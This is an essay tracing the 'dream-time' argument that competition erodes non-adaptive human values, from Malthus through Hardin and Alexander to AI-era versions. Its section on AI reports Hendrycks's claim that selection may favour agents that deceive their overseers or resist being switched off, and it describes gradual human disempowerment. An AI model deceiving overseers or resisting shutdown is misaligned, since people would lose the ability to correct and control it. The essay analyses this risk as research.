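# The dream-time argument: will competition erase human values that do not help their holders compete?

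## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The dream-time argument is a prediction about what competition does to human values over long periods. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*. He wrote that people in today's rich societies are free to act on beliefs and values that do not help them survive or have more descendants, and that this freedom will end once competition catches up with growth. The essay is about our distant descendants in general. Other writers have since applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, and their version does not require any AI to disobey or deceive anyone.

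Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, and each has an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. An owner here is the person, firm or state whose instructions an AI carries out. The first owner wants more of everything, so the AI reinvests every return in factories, computing power and land. The second owner also wants to grow richer, but spends a fifth of the returns each year on paintings, long holidays and the care of a disabled brother. The first fortune grows faster, and if nothing changes it will eventually make up nearly all of their combined wealth. The first owner's values then determine how most resources are used, even though nobody persuaded the second owner to change values or stole anything.

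Obedience, then, determines whether an owner's resources go where the owner wants, but not how large a share of the world's resources the owner will have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems will not want to dominate us, because a drive for control is typical of creatures that had to compete for resources, whereas developers and users select AI for being useful. Even if this is true, it does not answer the dream-time argument, because the competitors here are the owners, and a perfectly submissive AI would still pursue growth for an owner who wanted it.

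Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, though their main concern is machines replacing people in work, government and culture. Their coauthor David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, comes closer to the dream-time argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. By default, he expects evolutionary pressure to select for beings that like "growth for growth's sake".

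### Values, fitness and selection

In this report, a value is anything an owner will give up resources for as an end in itself. A firm that plants a garden only because rested staff work better does not value the garden in this sense, but it would if it were willing to keep the garden at a loss.

Fitness comes in two kinds, and conflating them causes much confusion. Reproductive fitness is how many surviving descendants a trait or value leaves its holders, compared with rivals. Resource fitness is how fast the wealth or territory controlled by a value's holders grows, compared with that of rivals. A childless investor who leaves a growing fund to like-minded managers has high resource fitness but no reproductive fitness. A farming family with ten children and one small plot may have high reproductive fitness but low resource fitness. A non-adaptive value makes its holders lose ground on one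 of these measures, so anyone who calls a value non-adaptive has to specify which measure they mean. Hanson's leading example concerns reproductive fitness (rich people have far fewer children than they could afford), while the case of the two owners concerns resource fitness.

An expansionist value treats growth or the capture of resources as an end in itself. The first owner holds such a value only if the reinvesting serves no further goal. Someone who reinvests for three centuries in order to build a cathedral at the end has a different value, even though the accounts would look the same until then.

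The Malthusian condition is a state in which population grows until average income is near subsistence, the level that just keeps people alive and replacing themselves. Hanson expects it to return because growth in total income must eventually slow almost to nothing, and any group that keeps multiplying will then outgrow it. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. The condition can apply to an economy's workers but not its owners, and the workers need not be human. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, raises the possibility that AI workers' wages fall to subsistence, because computing power can be expanded quickly, while human owners live comfortably on capital income.

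Selection is a change in how common values are because their holders grow at different rates. It is distinct from people changing their minds, which nobody in the two-owner case does. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and they carry over to values with little strain:

- Variation: holders differ in what they value.
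- Differential growth: those differences affect how fast their numbers or holdings grow.
- Transmission: whoever controls the resources later tends to resemble, in the relevant respect, whoever controlled them before.

Lewontin's conditions for selection require no particular mechanism of inheritance. They allow cultural as well as genetic inheritance, which Lewontin lists side by side, so a will, a company charter or an AI's standing instructions could all serve as the mechanism. Lewontin also notes that the conditions do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, selection can act on the two owners without either taking anything from the other.

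Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a single winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, two of which have obvious counterparts among owners. In the first, each type spreads when it is rare and declines when it is common, which leaves a stable mixture. Honest dealing might work like this if a reputation for it is most valuable when few others have one. In the second, from the philosopher Samir Okasha, a trait is linked to success and runs in families but need not spread, because some holders have many offspring who do not take after them, while others have few who do. For example, a ruthless founder might leave a vast fortune to grandchildren who collect paintings, while a minor one has an only child who is just as ruthless.

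### How a group's share changes

Suppose group *i* starts with a share *s*ᵢ(0) of all wealth, and its wealth grows at a steady rate *r*ᵢ. Its share at time *t* is proportional to its starting share times exp(*r*ᵢ*t*), where exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the total over all groups gives the share itself:

*s*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ(0) exp(*r*ᵢ*t*) / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(0) exp(*r*ⱼ*t*)

With only two groups, A and B, it is easier to follow the ratio of their shares:

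ln[*s*_A(*t*) / *s*_B(*t*)] = ln[*s*_A(0) / *s*_B(0)] + (*r*_A − *r*_B)*t*

Cell biologists use the same equation. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses it to predict how two lines of cancer cells will fare against each other from their growth rates, assuming that both grow exponentially and do not interact.

In a numerical example, the two owners each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The reinvestor's wealth grows at the full 5 per cent. The spender uses a fifth of the return, so the spender's wealth grows at 4 per cent.

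| Years | Reinvestor's wealth | Spender's wealth | Spender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 1,218 | 739 | 38% |
| 100 | 14,841 | 5,460 | 27% |
| 200 | 2.2 million | 298,000 | 12% |
| 500 | 7.2 trillion | 48.5 billion | 0.7% |

After a century the spender is more than fifty times richer than at the start, and has enjoyed the paintings and holidays too. Only the spender's share of total wealth falls. A head start delays this fall but does not prevent it. If the spender began with 99 per cent of all wealth, the reinvestor would catch up after about 460 years.

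The speed at which shares change depends on the difference between the growth rates, not their ratio. Chevin (2010) makes this point in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, correcting biologists' common habit of using the ratio. A gap of one percentage point shifts shares equally fast whether the rates are 5 and 4 per cent or 50 and 49 per cent. But an owner who always spends a fifth of the returns would grow one point slower than an owner who reinvests everything if returns were 5 per cent, and ten points slower if they were 50 per cent, so faster growth would speed up selection.

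The result in the table holds only if the gap between the two growth rates persists. If the spender instead spends one unit every year, the same sum as in the first year of the table, that sum soon becomes trivial beside the fortune. The two growth rates converge, and the spender's share settles at about 44 per cent instead of falling towards zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the things people value cost a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of what they own. Limits on total resources can also close the gap. Chevin describes two types of organism that grow at different speeds but can reach the same maximum population. As they approach that maximum, selection between them fades to nothing. Similarly, once owners had divided up everything there was to own, their shares might stop changing, unless one could take from another.

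Economists have studied resource fitness directly, under other names. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) surveys models in which traders bet on uncertain events and wealth shifts to those whose saving and investment rules make it grow fastest. In one model, a trader who saves at the highest rate and spreads investments according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. In another, each trader has a survival index that adds together patience and accuracy of belief, so patience can make up for error. Every trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) calls it a problem for such theories that evolution "favors the patient over the smart". Patience is a value as this report uses the word, so these results are about as close as economics comes to a proof of the dream-time mechanism.

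These results also hold only under certain conditions. Blume and Easley show that the result can fail if traders cannot insure against every outcome. Over-optimists may then bid asset prices so high that better-informed traders choose to save less, and lose out. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy that new people without wealth keep entering. It settles into a state where either the most patient own all the capital or less patient people keep some of it indefinitely.

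Owners can also grow unequal for reasons other than saving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that fast technological change may reward reckless companies and countries with faster growth, and may favour whoever is most willing to grab newly valuable resources first. An owner with scruples about claiming unowned land would end up with less than one without them, even if both saved at the same rate.

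*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models the same mechanism, but with AIs that hold resources and care about humans to varying degrees. If the AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, a single AI that cares too little is enough to push the human share down to a low threshold in finite time. The paper also finds that under some conditions competition among AIs raises the human share, by affecting the price of what humans supply. The damage therefore comes from differences in growth that accumulate, rather than from competition itself.

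### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument can take a numbered form. After each step comes what would make it false.

1. Abundance lets people hold values that lower their fitness. *False if the values in question help their holders after all, say by winning them allies or mates.*
2. Values pass to those who later control resources. *False if heirs, successors and later AIs regularly end up with different values.*
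3. Holders of less costly values gain share. *False if costly values slow growth by an amount that shrinks to nothing as wealth rises.*
4. This lasts long enough to matter. *False if the gap in growth closes or reverses before shares have moved far.*
5. Nothing stops it. *False if governments or agreements among owners can hold back the fastest growers for good.*
6. So only subsistence-level or expansionist values remain. *False, even if the first five steps hold, if some of what people care about belongs to the fastest way of growing.*

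Hanson concedes the fifth point in his essay, which predicts a return to subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it". Safeguards weaker than central control may exist. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research group, has modelled competition between states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports the finding that citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. The result is narrow, but it suggests that the number of competitors matters, as well as whether there is a ruler over them.

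The sixth step, as stated, is the weakest inference because it combines two outcomes that have different causes. Reproductive fitness and free fertility together lead to subsistence-level values, meaning the values of holders who spend nothing beyond what keeps them alive and competing. Expansionist values follow from resource fitness. The two-owner case supports only the second outcome, and nobody in it comes near subsistence. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, traces human values to the same Malthusian competition that produced the rest of life's complexity, which makes it odd to assume that more competition must remove them all.

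The argument also needs more support for the word "only". Under the share formula, a group's share can approach zero but never reach it, and after five hundred years the spender in the example still has 48.5 billion units of wealth to devote to paintings. For the spender's values to disappear, the reinvestor's growth has to make the spender's life unaffordable or insecure. In Duvenaud's sketch of how that might happen, people live in luxury beside a growing machine economy for a long time. After the economy has doubled enough times, land or energy becomes scarce again, and the acre that supports one human family could support millions of artificial minds. The family then has to outbid those minds or rely on them to keep respecting its title to the land.

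## How the argument developed, from Malthus to "Meditations on Moloch"

Most of the dream-time argument is older than Hanson's essay, but its parts were developed separately. In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that population growth pushes people back to subsistence, but he did not include selection on values. Twentieth-century writers added selection, at first only for the desire to have children. In 2014, Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" extended the argument to nearly everything people care about.

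### Malthus on population and food

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, the English clergyman and economist Malthus assumed that people need food and that sexual desire will not weaken. He concluded that an unchecked population multiplies by a constant factor in each period, and he took as his guide the United States, where the population doubled every 25 years. He thought the food supply could at best grow by a constant amount in each period. As an example, he supposed that Britain had seven million people with enough to eat, and that farmers could add food for another seven million every 25 years. After a century of unchecked growth, there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

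Britain would never reach 112 million, because food shortages would slow population growth long before then. Once food for seven million has to feed eight million, wages fall and food prices rise, so the poor put off marriage and more of their children die. Cheap labour also encourages farmers to clear new land. The food supply catches up with the population, families grow again, and the cycle restarts. Living standards rise and fall around subsistence level without moving away from it for long.

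This is not yet selection in Lewontin's sense, because Malthus gives everyone the same desire and so leaves no variation for selection to work on. But he did argue that hardship would destroy one value, benevolence. The philosopher William Godwin had imagined a society of equals moved by benevolence. Malthus supposed that such a society existed and argued that its prosperity would increase its population until, within fifty years, want had made people selfish again. In his account, benevolent people change how they behave because they are hungry, not because selfish people outbreed them. Charles Darwin, who read Malthus in 1838, added that if more creatures are born than can survive, inherited differences affect which ones do.

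In his second edition (1803), Malthus put his hopes in "moral restraint", meaning staying chaste and delaying marriage until one could support a family. But if people differ in restraint, and children take after their parents, the restrained will leave fewer descendants than everyone else.

### Charles Galton Darwin and the wish for children

Charles Galton Darwin, a theoretical physicist and a grandson of Charles Darwin, based a forecast on that problem in *The Next Million Years* (1952). A contemporary review, Time's *Million-Year Prophecy*, calls his method "social physics". Billions of gas molecules exert a steady pressure even though each one moves unpredictably, and C. G. Darwin thought that large numbers of people were predictable in the same way. He expected reasonably well-fed peoples to double in number every century, and so to grow by a factor of 1,024 in a thousand years and about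 a million in two thousand. He regarded the comfort of his own day as a brief golden age that science had made possible by improving farming and transport. This golden age closely resembles Hanson's dream time, although C. G. Darwin worried far more about hunger than about values.

Darwin knew that birth control might seem to refute him. He answered that peoples who do not limit their births will supplant those who do, which Time likens to Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. He gave the details a year later in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (Darwin, 1953), a reply to Frederick Osborn of the American Eugenics Society, who believed that voluntary family planning could keep population in line with resources. Darwin asked what would happen if chemists invented a contraceptive pill cheap enough for everyone. He expected it to cause two kinds of selection.

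Selection for larger families can work through creeds or through instinct. A religion that forbids the pill will tend to have the largest families, and since most children adopt their parents' creed, its share of the population will grow without any genetic change. As for instinct, Darwin said that until now people have had children mainly because of sexual desire, with parental feeling as a weaker support. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, so family size comes to depend on how much people want children for their own sake, which varies a good deal from person to person. Those who want children most will have the most, so the wish will spread. Darwin expected this to take thousands of years and to be painless, since nobody has to starve. But he called it one of the "deadliest menaces" to the human race, because a desire for children as strong as today's desire for sex would end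 any prospect of general prosperity.

C. G. Darwin conceded that his argument would fail if contraception turned out not to reduce family size, and added that the new instinct to want children would develop only as far as the human race needed it. He conceded more than he had to, because selection acts on differences between people even when a population is replacing itself. If people who want more children have more, and pass that wish on to them, the wish spreads whether the average family has one child or five.

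C. G. Darwin has more trouble showing that the wish for children is inherited. Blaney (2012), in *Charles Galton Darwin and the Eugenics Movement*, notes that he offered no evidence for it, and finds him much less rigorous about heredity than about physics. Darwin was president of Britain's Eugenics Society for six years in the 1950s, and he believed that well-off people were more likely than others to carry hereditary ability and were having too few children. Osborn replied with recent American studies in which people with higher incomes had the most children. Those studies are evidence against Darwin's belief about class, but not against his argument about wanting children, which does not require one sort of parent to be better than another.

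The book's time scale is also in tension with one of its predictions. C. G. Darwin chose a million years because he thought a new species takes roughly that long to evolve, so human nature would stay much the same until then. Yet he expected one of the strongest human desires to change within thousands of years. Perhaps he thought of this as a small adjustment, but if one instinct can change that quickly, he needed a reason to assume the others would not. The Spectator's *A Depressing World* (1952) did not accept another premise, that man is a wild animal whom no master can breed to order, and reported "several fallacies" without naming them.

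He offered almost no remedy. Limiting population would take a strong world government, and he doubted that any such government would last more than a few centuries. Once it weakened, groups that defied the limit would grow faster than the rest. He considered family planning a palliative, like a drug that eases an old patient's last years.

### Hardin and the loss of conscience

The ecologist Garrett Hardin took up the argument in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968. In the article's famous example, herdsmen share a pasture that is open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow gets the whole gain, while everybody shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

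The pasture example involves no selection. The herdsmen's incentives are enough to ruin the pasture, even if the herdsmen are identical and all foresee and regret the outcome. The selection argument comes later, under the heading "Conscience is self-eliminating", where Hardin considers asking people to have fewer children for the common good. Some will respond more than others, and those who ignore the appeal will have more children. If the children resemble their parents, each generation will contain fewer people who respond to such appeals. Hardin credits the point to C. G. Darwin, who had predicted in a lecture that *Homo contracipiens* would give way to *Homo progenitivus*.

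Hardin improved on C. G. Darwin's argument by recognizing that it works whether parents pass on their traits through genes or upbringing. He also replaced Darwin's fear that people would want children too much with the fear that they would stop responding to moral appeals. He claimed this would happen wherever a society asks the users of a commons to hold back out of conscience.

That extension needs a step Hardin did not supply. A couple who limit their family for reasons of conscience have fewer children by definition. A herdsman who keeps one cow fewer for the same reason is a little poorer, but he leaves fewer successors only if poorer herdsmen have smaller families, lose their land, or find fewer imitators. Hardin also did not consider that a reputation for restraint might bring a herdsman better partners.

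His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning laws and taxes that bind everyone because a majority of those affected accept them. He concluded that people must give up the freedom to breed. Such coercion would protect conscientious people as well as the pasture, since holding back would no longer put them behind their neighbours.

### Alexander's Moloch

Over the next decades, writers extended the argument beyond population. Hanson applied it to colonists racing through space in 1998, Nick Bostrom to the future evolution of minds in 2004, and Hanson again to present-day values in a 2009 essay. The version that reached the most readers was *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for whatever drives people to build a world that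 none of them wants.

The essay begins with fourteen cases. Ten are what Alexander calls multipolar traps, in which each competitor gains by giving something up but all end up worse off: the prisoner's dilemma, an auction in which the losing bidder also pays, a polluted lake, the Malthusian trap, cut-throat capitalism, families who need two incomes to bid for the same houses, the adoption of farming, arms races, cancer, and governments that undercut each other's taxes to attract business. The other four, including science and education, are partial cases, where bad incentives hold a system in place without such fierce competition.

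The lake example shows how individual incentives can leave everyone worse off. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so with no filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive to stop filtering. Once 400 farms have stopped, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the 600 farms still running filters earn $300 each.

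In Alexander's Malthusian example, the first rats on a fertile island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. They breed until the island can feed no more. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. A sect that limits its litters for everyone's benefit also dies out. A sect that practices cannibalism takes over if this gives it an advantage.

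Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. In a competition to maximise some quantity X, competitors get a chance to gain more X by sacrificing another value. Those who take it do well, and those who refuse disappear. Soon everybody has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. The process repeats until competitors have traded away every value that they can trade for X.

The rule fits the rats much better than it fits the lake. None of the fish farmers has disappeared, and all of them still want clean water. An enforceable agreement would restore their old income within months, because only their behaviour has changed. On the island, the art-loving rats are gone, and a treaty among the remaining rats would not bring back art, since none of them misses it. Alexander's list includes both kinds of case, incentive and selection. Arms races and the two-income trap are mainly matters of incentive,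 and cancer is plainly selection. Capitalism involves both, because an owner who would like to pay his workers more may cut their wages under pressure, or may refuse and go bankrupt. Only the selection cases support the claim that values themselves vanish.

Whether competition erases every value that doesn't help its holders compete also depends on how intense the competition is. The rats lose their art once the island is full, when an hour spent on it can mean starvation. Alexander accepts this, and gives four reasons why the world is not yet so bad. First, resources may exceed what the population needs, as in Hanson's dream time, which he cites. Second, physical limits make some sacrifices counterproductive. Exhausted slaves, for example, produce less for a slave driver. Third, firms and politicians have to satisfy customers and voters, which keeps competition roughly in line with what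 people want. Fourth, people can coordinate, through governments or through agreements like the one the fish farmers need.

He expects technology to weaken the first three. Machines that can work without rest would remove the physical limits. Copied minds would use up spare resources far faster than children do. Businesses that sell mostly to machines would no longer have to please human customers. Technology might improve coordination, but it might also help those who want to escape it.

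Alexander therefore looks to coordination for a remedy, and he thinks anything less than complete coordination will fail. A strict ruler might suppress competition inside one country, but Alexander expects that country to lose to foreign rivals who accept no such limits. His answer is a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that pursues human values and is powerful enough to stop anyone from outcompeting them. This is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Alexander knows building one would be dangerous, but he thinks the alternative is to wait for competition to finish erasing human values.

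One reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and suggests that the outlook is much better if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the lake example, that much goodwill would not keep the filters running. Switching off a filter gains the farmer $299 and costs his 999 neighbours $1 each, so he will leave it running only if he values a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more, and a farmer who is 95 per cent selfish values it at five cents. A little goodwill could still help by making farmers more willing to sign an agreement and report cheats. It offers less protection against selection, because selection removes goodwill that slows its holders' growth.

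### The argument enters work on AI

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the research group GovAI, called the idea "value erosion" in "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact" (2020). He started from a familiar worry, that companies or countries racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, and generalised it. If competition pushes them to sacrifice safety for performance, it should also push them to sacrifice any other value that trades off against performance. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he wrote, competition could spread "forms of life", such as countries, companies and autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values.

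Dafoe's list includes both owners and AIs, but selection among AIs is a different process from selection among owners. If all owners want the same things but their AIs differ in how scrupulous they are, selection can still occur among the AIs. In the two-owner case, the AIs are equally obedient, and selection acts on the owners instead.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that natural selection will act on AIs. He argued that AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions for selection because they differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some designs get copied more than others. He expected companies and armies under competitive pressure to hand over more and more work to whichever agents perform best. He thought this would favour agents that behave selfishly, in the biologist's sense that their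 behaviour helps their own kind to spread at others' expense. An agent that deceives its overseers when rules get in the way, or that is hard to switch off, might get more done and so spread. Humans would then lose control to AIs, even if those AIs were not hostile to them. Hendrycks proposed designing AI agents' goals carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

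Reliable obedience would answer much of Hendrycks's argument, since selection could no longer reward an AI for working against its owner. It would not prevent selection among owners. Selection among AIs and selection among owners can also reinforce each other. If less scrupulous AIs earn more, owners who are willing to use them will grow faster, which makes such AIs more common even if most owners would never choose them.

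*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, relies on a third mechanism, closer to the fish farms than to the rats. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want. A firm or ministry that keeps humans in charge risks falling behind one that does not, so it has an incentive to replace them whatever its managers would prefer. States that live on oil revenue, and so need little tax from their citizens, give some idea of the result.

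Selection occurs when institutions that hold out shrink or fail. But people could lose their influence even if the mix of human values stayed the same, because nobody would need their cooperation any longer. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence where it grows too large, and strengthening the ways people steer institutions. They also call for research on keeping whole societies aligned with human interests.

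### What the versions share and where they differ

In all of these texts, anyone who holds back alone loses out to those who do not. The remedies therefore have to cover everyone who might otherwise pull ahead, which is why they expand from Malthus's advice about marriage to Hardin's laws and then to Alexander's ruler of the universe, the Gardener. C. G. Darwin's doubt about world government applies to every remedy after Malthus's, since a limit that lapses once in a thousand years lets the fastest growers get ahead. The Gardener avoids this problem only if it never weakens and its goals never drift.

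The writers disagree about what to fear. Malthus and C. G. Darwin fear poverty, and would count a world of hungry people as a disaster even if those people were still kind and artistic. Hardin fears the loss of conscience, which could happen among well-fed people. Alexander fears the loss of everything that does not help in the competition, which could happen in an immensely productive world. Each of these outcomes could happen without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for another. For instance, a rising birth rate among people who want large families would support C. G. Darwin's argument, but it would do little to support Alexander's, because those people may love music as much as anyone.

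The arguments also depend on different amounts of selection. Malthus's requires none. C. G. Darwin's requires selection on a single desire, and the mechanism is easy to state because wanting children leads so directly to having them. Alexander's requires selection against every value that puts its holders at a disadvantage, for as long as it takes to remove all such values, and he supports this mostly with parables and with traps in which nobody's values change. Dafoe comes nearest to the two-owner case when he describes countries and companies that give up what they value in order to keep up, but his examples, like Alexander's fish farms, mostly show competitors yielding to pressure.

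## Why abundance would let non-adaptive values spread

Alexander's idea that spare resources protect human values comes from Hanson's *This is the Dream Time*, which describes the present as a short gap between two long eras of scarcity. Hanson borrowed the name from the dreamtime of Aboriginal Australian belief, in which events establish a people's values and laws. He thinks our era could shape the future similarly, because people now act on delusions while making choices that may permanently limit what their descendants can do, such as choices about nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots".

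### Why Hanson expects subsistence to return

Hanson's factor of 10^3000 comes from income doubling once a century for a million years, or 10,000 times. That is far slower than income grows today. Even at that pace, after only about 23,000 years, each of the galaxy's 10^70 atoms would have to yield as much income as the whole world economy does today. People may keep finding better uses for the same matter, so the number of atoms does not strictly cap income, but improvements on that scale are hard to imagine.

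Slow economic growth alone would not make people poor, because a population of constant size could live comfortably on a constant income forever. Hanson's argument also requires population to keep growing after income stops growing. He accepts that richer nations have fewer children, but points to Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, whose numbers grow much faster. If such a group starts as a millionth of humanity and doubles every century while everyone else's numbers stay level, it will equal the rest of humanity after 2,000 years. If total income is constant, average income will have halved, and it will keep falling until people can afford only enough children to replace themselves.

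This assumes what Hanson calls "freedom of fertility", meaning that nobody stops the group from growing. A reader commenting on the essay objects that rulers will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them trouble, so some regions may sink to subsistence while others stay rich. That could happen, but the rich regions would have to keep out migrants and armies from the growing ones for as long as they wanted to stay rich. Hanson also assumes, without argument, that the group's descendants will keep wanting large families for thousands of years.

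Hanson expects our descendants to be poor but "basically happy". He compares them to our foraging ancestors, who lived near subsistence in a world that changed slowly. Foragers believed many false things, but their habits suited their surroundings, so their errors rarely did them much harm. He expects our descendants' behaviour to be similarly well adapted.

### What makes the present unusual

In Hanson's account, wealth protects people from their mistakes. A subsistence farmer who plants at the wrong time because of an omen may starve, but an office worker who loses a year's savings in a foolish scheme will still have enough to eat. Rapid change makes mistakes more common, because habits that suited our ancestors no longer fit. It also makes people slower to dismiss strange ideas, because they have seen many apparently impossible things happen. Wealth and rapid change matter in combination,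 because inherited habits would still serve people fairly well in a rich world that never changed, and people with unsuitable habits would often die of them in a poor world that changed quickly.

Hanson also thinks prosperity makes people signal more, that is, do more to show others what they are like. For our ancestors, few physical goods lasted from good times to bad, but allies and a good reputation did. He argues that people therefore evolved to put more effort into charity, medicine, morals and patriotism when times were good. By ancestral standards, times in rich countries are always good, so people there keep putting more effort into them. They are mostly unaware of the motive. When they pay for a relative's doctor, for example, they believe they do it to make the relative well, but they do it partly to show that they care.

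Hanson's remaining reasons concern how people think and what influences them. He distinguishes a "near" mode of thought, for practical matters close at hand, from a "far" mode, for distant and abstract ones. He believes far mode evolved largely to make a good impression, and so tolerates flattering errors. People now rely on it more because more of what affects them is far away. They also face super-stimuli, which are stronger, artificial versions of things humans evolved to like. Our ancestors heard music and stories occasionally, in safe places where they could let their guard down, but people today can have professionally produced music and stories all day. Skilled writers and speakers also exploit an old weakness for eloquence and a good story, often to tell audiences what they want to hear.

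Hanson sketches each of these mechanisms in a few sentences and measures none of them. Wealth lets people with non-adaptive values survive, but it does not maintain their share of the population or of resources. The spender in the two-owner case became more than fifty times richer in a century, but their share of the two owners' combined wealth still fell. Non-adaptive values can spread under abundance only if people adopt them faster than selection reduces their holders' share. Signalling, super-stimuli and skilled persuasion might all cause this, so the argument depends on them more than on the wealth buffer.

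### False beliefs and non-adaptive values

Hanson uses the word "delusions" for both false beliefs and non-adaptive values, but we can tell them apart by considering what someone would do after learning the truth. Parents who buy a useless treatment because they think it works will stop once they find out that it doesn't, while parents who buy it to show devotion may continue. Similarly, a couple may stay childless because they wrongly believe that they cannot afford a child, or because they would rather travel. The couple who would rather travel may have made no mistake, even though their choice lowers their reproductive fitness.

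False beliefs make people fail by their own standards, so people have a reason to correct them even without pressure from competitors. An obedient AI that gave good advice would remove many such errors without changing its owner's values. It might help the spender in the two-owner case find better paintings. So AI could end much of what Hanson calls delusion while the values he considers non-adaptive survived.

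Some false beliefs also raise fitness. Hanson says that people are overconfident in their abilities because this convinces others to trust them. Evidence that people today are unusually deluded is therefore weak evidence that their values are unusually harmful to fitness. Several of his examples, such as medicine that does not improve health and education that does not make people more productive, could result from mistaken beliefs alone. Low fertility is better evidence of a non-adaptive value, if people have few children because they prefer to.

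### Values that respond to conditions

Perhaps people in rich societies hold unusual values because human values depend on circumstances. Someone who shares food after a good harvest and hoards it after a bad one may have had the same disposition both times.

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that how a society captures energy determines its values. In his account, foragers tend to oppose hierarchy and are quite tolerant of violence. Farmers accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas favour most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. His opening example is a Greek villager he met in 1982, who was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. The man told a student that his wife wasn't riding because she didn't have a donkey.

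A LessWrong review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* explains why Morris thinks each set of values suited its time. Farming states often could not hire enough workers for big projects, since families with enough land preferred to work it themselves, so rulers forced people to work. Farming societies whose members believed in rank also did better against their neighbours. Factories later paid wages high enough to attract free workers, and industrial societies that wasted the talents of people outside the elite fell behind.

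Morris does not clearly distinguish between people adjusting their values and societies replacing one another. He describes values as traits that "people adjust to maximize their effectiveness", but he also credits "the competitive process of cultural evolution". Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, takes him to mean that some values make societies fitter and more likely to survive, which would be selection.

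One of Morris's own stories fits flexible response better. As graduate students in Kenya, he and a companion were determined not to rely on underpaid local labour the way colonial anthropologists had, but they could not manage alone and hired women to fetch water and cook. In his review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) doubts that Morris's values changed at all. He argues that Kenya and England belong to the same global economy, so Morris already depended on poorly paid labour at home, where he did not have to see it. The story is also weak evidence because people often act against their values under pressure without giving them up.

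Hanson reviewed the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*. He accepts that selection shaped the values of foragers and farmers. Foraging lasted for many thousands of generations and farming for a few hundred, and both groups were so poor that a small advantage could let one society replace another. But industry has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people are now too rich for material want to cause much selection. Hanson says the World Values Survey, which tracks values across many countries, mostly shows the same people changing their values over time, largely because they got richer, rather than successful nations or individuals displacing the rest.

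The review explains modern values as what human nature produces when people feel rich, whereas Hanson's 2009 essay explains them as a kind of malfunction that happens when old instincts meet new conditions. Even on the review's account, these values can lower fitness, and Hanson finds it hard to see low fertility as an adaptation. Morris had suggested that rich people with few children might still win if others copied their minds many times as computer emulations.

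In a later post, *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that people in rich societies are returning to forager values, and that weak cultural selection helps this happen. He asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify them. Of the changes the models could classify, 89 per cent of those in the last century were shifts towards forager ways, compared with 37 per cent of those between 1400 and 1726. But the same models both chose and scored the changes, and they may have picked up the theory from Hanson's writing.

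Some of Morris's critics question how much his theory can explain. The classicist Richard Seaford, replying in the same volume, cites classical Athens as a farming society that does not fit the theory. According to Pitetti, Seaford also objects that Morris simply assumes that competition and efficiency drive cultural change. Ranalli suggests that Athens and Venice were relatively egalitarian because trade rewarded individual initiative. If so, conditions still affect values, but how people organise their work matters more than how much energy they use.

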